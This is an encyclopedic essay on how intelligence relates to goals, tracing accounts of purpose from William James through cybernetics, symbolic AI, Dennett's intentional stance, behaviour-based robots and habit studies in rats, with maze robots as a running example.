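# Intelligence and Goals

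## Three questions about intelligence and goals

Psychologists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have long disagreed about how intelligence relates to goals. Many AI researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Others define it through learning, adaptation or prediction and leave goals out. Researchers also disagree about whether a very intelligent system could have a trivial goal, and whether a machine needs anything inside it that deserves to be called a goal in order to perform well. These are three separate questions, and it helps to name each one.

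The *definition question* is whether a definition of intelligence has to mention the achievement of goals. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 70-odd definitions. Of the 18 from AI researchers, nine use the word "goal" and another uses "ends". Of the 35 from psychologists, only five mention a goal, end, objective or purpose, and none of the 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources does. The difference between fields is probably smaller than these counts suggest, because a definition based on problem solving implies a goal without using the word. Legg and Hutter think that many of the definitions express the same idea in different words, and they condense them into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". But it is hard to find a goal in Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" or in Herbert Woodrow's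 "capacity to acquire capacity".

The *content question* is whether it matters what the goals are. In the same collection, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel counts only "complex goals", and the psychologist Howard Gardner counts only problems and products that some culture values. The psychologist Robert Sternberg is more permissive. He describes intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain", within one's own social setting. The orthogonality thesis is a later and more general form of the permissive view, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

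The *architecture question* is whether a system that achieves goals must contain goals. Kugele and Franklin (2020), in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, think generally intelligent systems will probably have to act "in pursuit of their own agendas". The psychologist James Drever's 1952 definition of intelligence is stricter about what must happen inside the system, since it requires the individual to be aware, "however dimly", of how its behaviour relates to an objective.

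Answering one of these questions does not commit anyone to an answer to the others. Legg and Hutter's definition concerns what an agent achieves and sets no condition on its internal workings, so a person can accept it and still call a machine with no stored goal intelligent. "Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals" therefore does not imply "an intelligent machine will have goals of its own". The second claim depends on the architecture question, which the definition does not answer.

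### A robot in a maze

Suppose an engineer wants a small robot to reach a marked cell in a 16-by-16 maze. The engineer could build the robot in at least three ways.

The first robot is a planner. It stores a map of the maze and the coordinates of the marked cell. It labels its own cell 0, every cell one step away 1, every unlabelled neighbour of those cells 2, and so on until it labels the marked cell. Then it traces a path on the map from the marked cell back to its own, choosing a neighbour with the next lower label at each step. The reverse of this path is a shortest route to the marked cell.

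A wall-follower is much simpler. Its one fixed rule is to keep the left-hand wall beside it while moving forward. It has no map or coordinates. Unless the engineer adds a sensor for the mark, it will drive through the marked cell without stopping.

For the third version, the engineer solves the maze in advance and writes a table with one move for each of the 256 cells. The robot looks up its current cell and makes the listed move.

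Engineers have raced planners against wall-followers. The magazine IEEE Spectrum organised a contest for maze-running "micromice", with finals in New York in 1979. Fifteen robots entered and six solved the maze at least once. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The amazing micromice* (1979), two of them, Moonlight Special and Moonlight Express, explored on their first run, stored the junctions in memory, and took the shortest route on their second and third runs. But the $1,000 grand prize went to Moonlight Flash, a wall-follower built by the same team. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The battle of the wall huggers* (1979), the shortest route was 8 metres long, while a robot following the right-hand wall had to travel 15.83 metres. Moonlight Flash covered the longer route in 30.04 seconds on its first attempt.

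That maze had an entrance and an exit, and a robot that stays in contact with one wall will always come out of such a maze. In 1980 the organisers of the first European contest put the goal in the centre and left a circuit open around it. Caplinger (1980), in *On Micromice and the First European Micromouse Competition*, calls this circuit a moat: a wall-follower travels round it and returns to the start without ever reaching the goal. (The cleverer designs hardly did better. Nine robots came to the London finals, and only one reached the centre, once, after some human handling. Most of the trouble lay in sensors and steering.)

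The table of moves has a different weakness, which is its size. For one maze and one marked cell, it needs 256 entries. To cover every possible marked cell in that maze, it needs 65,536. If the walls can change as well, the table becomes too large to build, because a 16 by 16 maze has 480 possible inner walls, which allow more than 10^144 arrangements. The planner's short program works for all of them, provided its map is right.

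### Three senses of "goal"

Does the robot have the goal of reaching the marked cell? The answer depends on which of three things "goal" means.

A *represented goal* is a description of a wanted outcome that a system holds in memory and uses to choose its actions. The planner's represented goal is the coordinates, and if the engineer changes those two numbers, the robot drives somewhere else. The wall-follower has no represented goal. The table is a less obvious case, because all its moves lead towards one cell, which a patient reader could identify. But the robot never uses a description of that cell to choose a move, and the engineer has to rewrite entries throughout the table to send the robot elsewhere. A design like the planner's, in which represented goals drive the choice of actions, is called a *goal-oriented architecture*.

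An *attributed goal* is one that an observer ascribes to a system because doing so helps predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the example of a chess computer too complicated for its opponent to follow in detail. The opponent can still predict its moves by working out the most rational move, given the aims of chess and the information the computer has. Dennett regards attributing goals to the computer as a practical decision, and thinks doubts about whether it "really" has desires are misplaced. A spectator could reasonably attribute the same goal to any of the three robots after watching it arrive. If someone builds a moat, however, that goal no longer helps predict what the wall-follower will do.

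*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this kind of judgement into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons, and compares two explanations. Under the "device" explanation, the triangle reacts to whatever is in front of it and to its own last move. Under the "agent" explanation, it heads for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. The explanations start at even odds, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to update the odds from the triangle's path. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it just turned at each wall, the probability of a device was 1.00 to two decimal places. This second result is a little weaker than it looks, because the observer considered only the four balloons as possible goals and so could not consider avoiding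 walls as a goal. An attributed goal depends partly on which goals the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues accept this by presenting the result as a subjective probability.

A *designer's goal* is the outcome for which someone built, selected or trained a system, whether or not the system represents it. All three robots have the same designer's goal. In the planner, it is also a represented goal. In the table, the engineer has already converted it into moves. For the wall-follower, much of it may lie outside the robot, in the design of the maze. UK Micromouse's *Wall Follower Rules* (2009) set up a separate, easier class of contest in which the organisers arrange the walls so that a robot following the left-hand wall will eventually reach the centre.

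### Policies, rewards and kinds of goal

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what a system does in each situation. All three robots have policies, and the table is a policy written out in full.

A *reward* is a number that a learning agent receives from its environment and is meant to accumulate. In Orseau and colleagues' grid world, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else. An engineer could give a robot this reward and let it learn a policy by trial and error, but that policy might resemble the table more than the planner. Training with a reward therefore does not guarantee that the robot will represent a goal.

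A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes and so ranks them by preference. Arriving in 30 seconds might get a 2, arriving in 60 seconds a 1, and never arriving a 0.

A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one that it pursues as a means to something else. If reaching the marked cell is the planner's final goal, reaching the next junction on the route is an instrumental one. In Dennett's chess example, checkmate is the final goal and winning pieces is mostly instrumental. A *convergent instrumental goal* is one that serves almost any final goal. Keeping the battery charged is an example, because the robot needs power whichever cell the engineer marks.

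### How to judge a definition

Intelligence is a vague everyday concept, which raises the question of how to show that one definition of it is better than another. The most widely used answer comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1950 was comparing rival definitions of probability. He called replacing a vague concept with an exact one *explication*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the word "planet" as a simple example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted an exact definition that kept most of the old usage, made it much clearer, and excluded Pluto.

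Carnap gave four criteria for a good replacement:

- Similarity to ordinary use. People should be able to use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed. Zoologists took whales out of the class of fish.
- Exactness. The rules for using the concept should be precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness. The concept should help researchers to state many general laws or, in logic and mathematics, theorems.
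- Simplicity. The concept should be as simple as the other three criteria permit. This one mainly breaks ties.

These criteria can show that a new concept is better or worse than another, but not that it is true. The old concept has no sharp boundary, so there is nothing exact for the new one to match. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, quotes Carnap's view that asking whether such a solution is right or wrong "makes no good sense", and that one should ask how satisfactory it is. Each criterion is also a matter of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* stresses, and doing better on one often means doing worse on another. Chen gives the extreme example of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with what anyone means by the word. A more serious example is the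 psychologist Edwin Boring's proposal that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. This definition has been very fruitful in research on people, but it leaves out infants and animals, who cannot take the tests.

The maze robots illustrate this trade-off. Suppose someone defines maze intelligence as reaching the marked cell in the New York maze within ten minutes. The definition is exact and simple, but it ranks Moonlight Flash equal to the robots that mapped the maze, which most people would find odd. Testing the robots in many different mazes puts the planner ahead and brings the definition closer to ordinary use, but makes it somewhat less simple. Legg and Hutter address the same problem by including "a wide range of environments" in their definition.

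The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication does not solve a philosophical problem and only serves "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and may disappear once the language is more precise. Strawson's objection seems to have some force in the case of intelligence, because a person who wonders whether a machine is really intelligent may feel that even an exact score over many mazes does not answer the question.

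The criteria also don't lead everyone who uses them to the same definition. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) applies a version of them and arrives at "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which doesn't mention goals. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argues that success at tasks should count for more, partly because that is closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. Chen uses the same four criteria and defines intelligence as the ability to predict combined with the ability to benefit from predictions. The criteria are good for ruling out bad definitions, but the choice among decent ones depends largely on what a researcher wants the definition for.

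They also apply mainly to the definition question. Whether a machine with no represented goal can reach the end of a maze is a question of fact, and Moonlight Flash did so in one maze in 1979. Whether such a machine could succeed in a very large range of mazes is a harder question of fact. The content question is partly about definition and partly about fact. Someone may stipulate that only worthwhile goals count towards intelligence, but no stipulation can determine whether a highly capable system could pursue a worthless one.

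### The order of the dispute

The dispute began over what it means to have a goal, which psychologists and philosophers discussed from 1890 onwards. The architecture question became prominent in the 1980s and early 1990s, when roboticists built machines that reached goals without representing them. Formal definitions of intelligence as goal achievement followed between 1997 and 2010, and from 2008 some researchers challenged the approach by searching without objectives. The orthogonality thesis made the content question prominent in 2012, and researchers have since also argued over whether capable systems must have goals. From 2019, new definitions of intelligence based on learning, reward and prediction reopened the definition question. Since 2022 most of the argument has been about language models.

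## Three accounts of having a goal, 1890 to 1987

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James looked for a test to distinguish intelligent action from mechanical action. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they stay pressed against it, even though a short detour round its edge would bring them closer. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet, but if a wall blocks his way, he climbs it or finds another way round. In another of James's examples, air bubbles lodge under an upturned jar of water, while a frog explores until it finds the rim and gets out. Romeo and the frog vary their path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and where they end up depends on accidents. James concluded that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them are "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality".

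A different frog is a hard case for this test. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one, though sometimes it just moves the stump in the air. The physiologists Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes took this as evidence of purpose. They saw no reason why the left leg should move if the irritated skin merely set off the right leg, as a trigger fires one barrel of a shotgun. James reported their argument without endorsing it.

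James thought that in an intelligent agent "the idea of the yet unrealized end" helps to determine what the agent does. This suggests a reason to doubt that a headless frog wants anything, since it may have no such idea. His view has an outward part, a constant end reached by varying means, and an inward part, an idea of that end. Later writers mostly built on one part and neglected the other.

### Purpose as feedback

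Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, built on the outward part. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to that work and regards it as central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The three men proposed to study any object by its inputs and outputs alone, and deliberately ignored its internal structure. They then classified behaviour in four steps:

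- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. A clock has a designer's goal, but its movement has no final condition, so its behaviour is not purposeful.
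- Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A target-seeking torpedo works like this. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any correction.
- Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object aims at where its goal is going to be. An amoeba just follows a source, while a cat runs to where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second order of prediction, because the thrower has to foresee two paths.

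"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour that feedback controls. The thermostat later became the standard example, though the paper does not mention it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when it measures 17. As the room warms, the measurement rises, and at 20 degrees the thermostat switches the heating off. Engineers call this *negative feedback*, because the system responds to a departure from 20 degrees by opposing it. If someone opens a window, the heating stays on longer, and the room will still reach 20 if the heater is powerful enough. This is a modest example of James's fixed end and varying means, because the target temperature stays the same while the heating time changes.

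Feedback devices were much older than the theory. *The Things We Do* describes a water clock in which Ktesibios kept the water at a constant level by a method similar to that of a modern flush toilet. By 1890 steam engines had long had governors, whose spinning arms spread as the engine sped up and so reduced the supply of steam. Yet James still quoted the philosopher Otto Liebmann's argument that nobody can imagine a clock noticing that it runs too slow and trying to correct itself. A governor does correct an engine's speed, and Rosenblueth and colleagues designed their definition so that they would not have to ask whether it notices anything.

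Feedback can fail by overcorrecting. Suppose a torpedo's target is 20 degrees to its right. If each correction turns the torpedo through half the error, the error falls to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. But if each correction is two and a half times the error, the torpedo turns 50 degrees, which puts the target 30 degrees to its left. After the next correction the target is 45 degrees to the right, and then 67.5 to the left. In general, a correction of *k* times the error leaves 1 − *k* times the error, so the error shrinks only when *k* is between 0 and 2. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, overcorrect in a similar way. When these patients lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it approaches the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function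 is to control this kind of feedback. Their definition thus led to a testable hypothesis about the brain, which counts in its favor on Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness.

The definition given by Rosenblueth and colleagues matches ordinary use less well, as the philosopher Richard Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). Some of his objections were that it counts too many things as purposeful. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a final condition with a definite relation to another event, so its behaviour should count as purposeful. Rosenblueth and colleagues had offered the roulette wheel as a machine designed for purposelessness, but under their definition its behaviour should also count as purposeful once someone adds a weight to it.

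Taylor also objected that the definition leaves too much out, because people pursue things that do not exist. In 1918, the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had given the example of a person hunting for a pin in a room that contains no pin. The hunt is purposeful, but there is no pin to send signals, and the hunter will never reach a definite relation to one.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor that there was little in their paper "to which he does not emphatically object". They partly conceded the first kind of objection by accepting a new class of passive purposeful behaviour, which covers the weighted roulette wheel and the compass needle, but they conceded nothing on method. They thought purpose was useful in science only if an observer could recognise it from the act, without speculating about the structure of whatever performs it. A car's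 pursuit of a man, for example, looks the same whether a driver or a mechanism steers. Taylor answered that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He used "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about the chair.

The car is a good reply to the claim that only living things can pursue anything, but it doesn't help with the missing pin, since the man in the road exists. A more promising reply is that the hunter's goal is a condition, having a pin in hand, and a condition can be unmet. The thermostat already works this way. When the room is at 17 degrees, no 20-degree room exists to send it signals, and it compares its measurement with a setting on a dial. But this reply requires looking inside the object for something that stands in for the goal, which the 1943 method ruled out.

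Counting the compass needle as having a goal also caused problems. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes how later philosophers, above all Ernest Nagel, tried to define goals by the outward pattern alone. They looked for *plasticity*, the ability to reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistence*, the ability to adjust when pushed off course. The system that keeps the water content of a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent has both. But so does a marble in a bowl, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns if someone nudges it.

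Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau gives counterexamples to several versions of this requirement. If the system needs two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the temperature changes the band's length while gravity pulls on the bob. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob above a magnet passes. Nagel's later version requires the system's own structure to produce the balance between disturbance and correction, as the governor does on a steam engine. But the marble's balance also depends on structure, since smashing the bowl would end that balance. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without mentioning value. His counterexamples show at least that returning to a state is too weak a condition for having a goal.

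### Purpose as a represented goal

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on a computer program, the General Problem Solver, that took up the inward part of James's view. The program stores a description of the present situation and a description of the wanted one. It also stores a set of *operators*, which are actions with conditions for their use, and a table that lists which operators change which kinds of difference. It solves problems by *means-ends analysis*:

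1. Compare the present situation with the goal. If they match, stop.
2. If they differ, pick out a difference.
3. Look up an operator that reduces differences of that kind.
4. If the operator's conditions hold, apply it and return to step 1. If they don't, make it a subgoal to bring them about, and treat the subgoal in the same way.

Newell and Simon gave the program the logic problem of turning "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". R was on the wrong side, so the program swapped the two halves. "If not P, then Q" had the wrong form, so the program replaced it with the equivalent "P or Q". Then it swapped P and Q, and the two expressions matched.

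Subgoals are easier to see in a maze. Suppose a locked gate separates a robot from the marked cell, and the key is in a cell on the robot's side. The first difference is in position, and the operator for reducing it is driving. Driving to the marked cell requires an open route, so opening the gate becomes a subgoal. The operator for a locked gate is unlocking, which requires the key, so getting the key becomes a further subgoal. To pick up the key, the robot must be in the key's cell. The route there is open, so the program can finally apply an operator. The finished plan is to drive to the key, pick it up, drive to the gate, unlock it, and drive to the marked cell.

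The order in which the program deals with differences matters. To unlock the gate, the robot must be at the gate and have the key. A program that dealt with position first would send the robot to the gate, then away to fetch the key, then back again. Newell, Shaw and Simon therefore had the program rank differences by difficulty and deal with the hardest first.

Treating goals as representations solves the problem of Taylor's missing pin. A description of a pin in the hand can guide a search whether or not the room contains a pin, just as the program can work towards a formula that no sequence of its operators will produce. On this account the marble has no goal, because it stores no description of the bottom of the bowl. The thermostat is a borderline case. It stores its dial setting, and changing the setting changes what it does, but it can detect only one kind of difference and apply only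 one operator.

In 1976 Newell and Simon went much further and proposed that storing and manipulating symbols is necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. This was a strong answer to the architecture question, but the General Problem Solver was modest evidence for it, because people had to supply the descriptions, the operators and the table of differences for each new kind of problem. Arguably, much of the intelligence lay in what those people supplied.

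Another question is what makes a stored symbol a description of anything. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer manipulates symbols by their shape alone, and that the symbols have meaning only for the people who use the computer. If Searle is right, the program's goal is a goal only when someone interprets it as one.

### Purpose as interpretation

Dennett accepted that conclusion and saw no defect in it. He developed his 1971 chess example into a general theory, which he set out in the essays of *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer uses the laws of physics and the thing's material state. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they rely on an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the *intentional stance*,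 the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and well.

On Dennett's account, even a thermostat has a goal, in a small way. An observer can say that it wants the room at 20 degrees, believes that the room is at 17, and will therefore turn on the heat. Dennett stressed that such a belief amounts to little, because little about the mechanism is specific to temperature. With a different sensor and output, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If an engineer gives it more ways to sense and warm the room, fewer interpretations will fit, but Dennett saw no exact point at which the device would begin to have real representations.

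He did exclude some things simpler than a thermostat, such as a lectern. Someone could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is already in the best place. This predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly, but anyone could have predicted it without mentioning beliefs. The marble in the bowl seems to be excluded too, because simple mechanics predicts its path at least as well as assuming that it wants to reach the bottom.

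Critics usually object that Dennett makes goals depend on the observer. Bedau raises three difficulties for a related proposal, that a system is goal-directed only relative to human interest in it. The proposal implies that there were no goal-directed systems before there were people, and that undiscovered species have no goals, since nobody takes an interest in them. Also, caring a great deal about whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl does not give the marble a goal.

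Dennett's fullest reply is the essay *Real Patterns* (1991). He argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of them, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a string of 1,000 binary digits that alternates between 0 and 1 can be described as "01, five hundred times", which is much shorter than the string. If ten of the digits are wrong, listing their positions takes about 100 binary digits, ten for each position, and the rule plus the list is still far shorter than the string. A pattern can therefore be real but imperfect, and people who sometimes act irrationally can still have goals.

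This answers Bedau's three difficulties fairly well. The pattern in an undiscovered animal's behaviour exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and caring about a marble doesn't shorten the description of its path. But some dependence on the observer remains, because two people may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions. Dennett accepted that there may be no further fact about which of them has found the agent's real goals.

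### The maze robots under each account

On the first two accounts, the wall-follower does not have the goal of reaching the marked cell. It uses feedback to correct its distance from the wall, but it receives no signals from the marked cell and stores no description of it. On Dennett's account, the answer depends on the maze. In New York in 1979, an observer who assumed that Moonlight Flash had the goal of getting out would have correctly predicted that it would, but would have wrongly expected it to take the 8-metre route. An observer who assumed that it follows the wall would have predicted both the exit and the route.

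The planner has a represented goal, and the intentional stance predicts its behavior well. It fits the feedback account less clearly. If it checks its position as it drives and corrects its errors, it resembles the torpedo. If it plans a route and then follows it without checking its position, it is closer to the snake, whose strike is purposeful but not corrected by feedback.

The accounts disagree most sharply about the robot with the table of moves. If someone lifts it into another cell, it looks up the move for that cell and heads for the mark again. From outside, it behaves just like a planner that checks its position, so Rosenblueth and colleagues would have to treat the two alike. Dennett has a similar reason to do so, because the description "it takes the shortest route to the marked cell", together with a map, replaces a list of 256 moves. On the represented-goal account, however,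 the robot has no goal, because it uses no description of the marked cell.

The philosopher Ned Block defended a similar verdict about intelligence in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and argued that it would have no intelligence, however well it talked. Nobody could build such a table, but Block needed only a machine that is possible in principle. The small table for one maze is practical to build, and it divides the accounts in the same way.

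James's test separates the two robots. If someone builds a new wall across the route, the robot with the table still makes the old move and pushes against the wall, as the filings push against the card. A planner that senses the wall can add it to the map and work out another route. An observer using either of the outward accounts would then have good reason to distinguish the robots without looking inside them.

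## Machines and animals that reach goals they do not represent, 1981 to 1995

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary toy cars that seem to have purposes. One of the simplest has a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each rear wheel. A wire runs from each sensor to the motor on the opposite side, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that motor turns. If a lamp stands ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, towards the lamp. Braitenberg called this vehicle aggressive because it speeds up as it gets closer to the lamp and crashes into it.

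If someone uncrosses the wires, the vehicle turns away from the lamp, and Braitenberg called it a coward. If the wires stay uncrossed but light slows the motors, the wheel nearer the lamp turns more slowly. The vehicle then turns towards the lamp, slows as it approaches, and comes to rest facing it, which Braitenberg compared to love.

The aggressive vehicle will chase a moving lamp, and signals from the lamp, its goal, correct its path, so it meets Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's test for purpose. But it does not represent that goal, because it stores no description of the lamp or of reaching it. The only way to give it a different goal is to change its wiring or sensors. Braitenberg thought that people who see only the behaviour of such a machine will usually imagine something more complicated inside it than is there.

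### Robots built in layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built real machines on a similar principle. His *subsumption architecture* divides a robot's control system into layers, each of which connects sensors to motors. The lowest layer works without the others. In his first robot, Allen, this layer prevented collisions. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it, and stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. The second layer made Allen wander by picking a new random heading about every ten seconds. The third made it explore by looking for distant places and steering towards them. A higher layer takes control by replacing some of the messages inside a lower layer, which otherwise keeps running. While the exploring layer steered Allen down a corridor, the collision layer could still push it around a chair.

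Each layer consists of *finite-state machines*, devices that have a few internal states and send each other short messages along fixed wires. No part of the robot stores a map or a list of goals for the other parts to use.

Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, collected drink cans from people's offices. According to *“Herbert” the Collection Machine*, it had an arm, a laser range scanner and a set of slow 8-bit processors. When the laser detected something shaped like a can, Herbert drove up until its arm was in front of the object. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning, without a command from the driving system. Sensors on the hand guided the fingers to either side of the can, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them. Once the hand had closed, the arm pulled back, even if a person had put the can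 between Herbert's fingers.

A program using means-ends analysis would have worked out that it had to be near the can before grasping it. Herbert did the steps in the right order because each one left the world in a condition that triggered the next. Collecting cans was the designers' goal, and an observer could reasonably attribute that goal to Herbert, but Herbert did not represent it.

### Pengi and the compiled goal

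Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, applied similar ideas to a faster task. Their paper *Pengi* (1987) describes a program that plays the video game Pengo. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin and the bees can all kick the blocks, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits. A long plan is of little use because the bees will probably have moved before the player can carry it out. Agre and Chapman thought everyday life was similar, and they called life "a continual improvisation" in a passage that Spector quotes in *Situated Activity*.

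Pengi's visual system places a few markers on the screen, for example on the bee it is chasing and on a block it might kick. A circuit chooses the next move based on how the marked things are arranged. The program identifies things only by their role in what it is doing, such as "the bee I am chasing". Because the circuit responds the same way to whichever bee is marked, it does not need separate rules for each one.

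Pengi is a less clear case than Herbert of a machine that reaches a goal it does not represent. Moving the marker to another bee redirects the chase, much as changing the coordinates redirects the maze planner, so the marker is arguably a small part of a represented goal. But Pengi stores no description of the outcome, a dead bee, and cannot work backwards from it to a series of moves.

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling found a way to turn an explicit goal into a machine that does not contain it. *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) describes Gapps, a language for doing this. The programmer writes a goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. For a robot that must reach a marked cell in a maze, one rule might be that it can pursue this goal by moving north if the cell is to the north and the way is clear. Before the robot runs, a compiler applies the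 rules until only sensor conditions and actions remain, then turns these into a program that a circuit can carry out.

According to the survey entry *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, the finished machine manipulates no symbols, and its designers can prove that it will respond within a fixed time. Rosenschein and Kaelbling could still describe the machine as knowing things. On their definition, a machine in a given state knows that the way is clear if the way is always clear when the machine is in that state. The designer can therefore reason about the machine's knowledge and goals in a logical language that the machine does not use. As Kaelbling explained in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, the designer supplies the symbolic specification.

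This method illustrates the difference between a goal the designer has and a goal the machine represents. It still requires reasoning, but the compiler does it in advance, and the circuit contains the results.

### Brooks's argument and Kirsh's reply

In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Brooks drew the much more general conclusion that moving around and reacting to a changing world are the hard parts of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. He inferred this from the fact that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and humans only about 2.5 million years ago. This doesn't seem like a strong argument, since a long delay before reasoning appeared could also mean that reasoning was hard to evolve.

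His other argument, about method, is better. Programs like the General Problem Solver start from a description that a person has already reduced to a few relevant facts, and Brooks thought this reduction was most of the work. A robot that keeps checking its sensors can use the world as its own model and does not have to keep a description up to date. In a later comment quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he allowed partial internal models of the world but repeated that "I reject explicit representations of goals within the machine".

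Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, accepted that this approach could go further than most people had expected. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, a player can test a piece by trying it in a gap, and a piece that fits never makes the rest of the puzzle harder, so the player doesn't need to look ahead. Kirsh thought a robot could manage without concepts in tasks like this, where visible cues are enough to choose each action and every mistake can be undone.

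Many human tasks require information that a person cannot get by looking at the object in hand. Someone laying a tea tray, for example, has to know how many guests are in the next room, how many cups still have to fit, and whether the stack will topple on the way to the parlour. Kirsh's other examples include predicting what other people will do, guarding against a danger that is still out of sight, and following advice from someone who sees the scene from another position.

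Kirsh's objection about goals was that Brooks's robots would have a "refrigerator model of desire". The robot opens the refrigerator and picks from what is there according to its strongest drive at that moment. This works for hunger and thirst. But a person may turn down a poor breakfast to get a voucher for a five-course lunch, and that choice involves weighing taste, comfort, diet and a meal that does not exist yet. Kirsh argued that an agent can weigh such desires only if it represents them separately.

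Kirsh often relied on intuition, and several of his arguments amount to saying it is hard to see how a robot could do certain things without concepts. He also admitted that concepts might not need language-like symbols inside the machine. He probably showed that robots are limited if they respond only to what they can currently sense, but he did not prove that intelligent machines need symbols.

Some of the dispute was about the word "representation". Kirsh noted that Brooks's robots were full of signals that varied with things in the world, such as edges, and that these count as representations on a loose definition. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, went further and called such systems "thoroughly symbolic". Simon had earlier helped to write the General Problem Solver. Whether a system represents its goals depends less on how the word is defined, because a represented goal describes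 how things should be, while a signal that varies with edges only carries information about how they are. The robot Herbert had no description of what should happen to its cans.

### Habits and goals in rats

Psychologists cannot look inside a rat for a represented goal as easily as engineers can look inside a robot. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a behavioural test. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free, whatever they did. Then they took the lever away and injected the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. This put some rats off the pellets they had worked for and others off the free ones. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food.

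If pressing still produced pellets during the test, a rat could learn to press less from getting pellets it now disliked, without representing a goal. The food therefore has to be withheld, so that the rat relies on what it learned earlier. If training only strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, the rat should press as much as before, because that link contains no information about food. If the rat presses because it expects a particular pellet and wants it, it should press less now that it dislikes the pellet.

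The rats that had learned to avoid the earned pellets pressed less than those that had learned to avoid the free ones. Since both groups had been made ill, illness alone cannot explain the difference. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned at different times: that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad. Psychologists call such behaviour *goal-directed* and the procedure *outcome devaluation*.

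Adams then varied the amount of training in a 1982 experiment. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats with no aversion. After 500 pellets, pressing had become a *habit*. Before devaluation, an observer could have predicted both groups' behaviour equally well by attributing the same goal to them. The difference appeared only when the value of the outcome changed, just as the maze planner and the robot with a table of moves differ when someone wants them to go to another cell.

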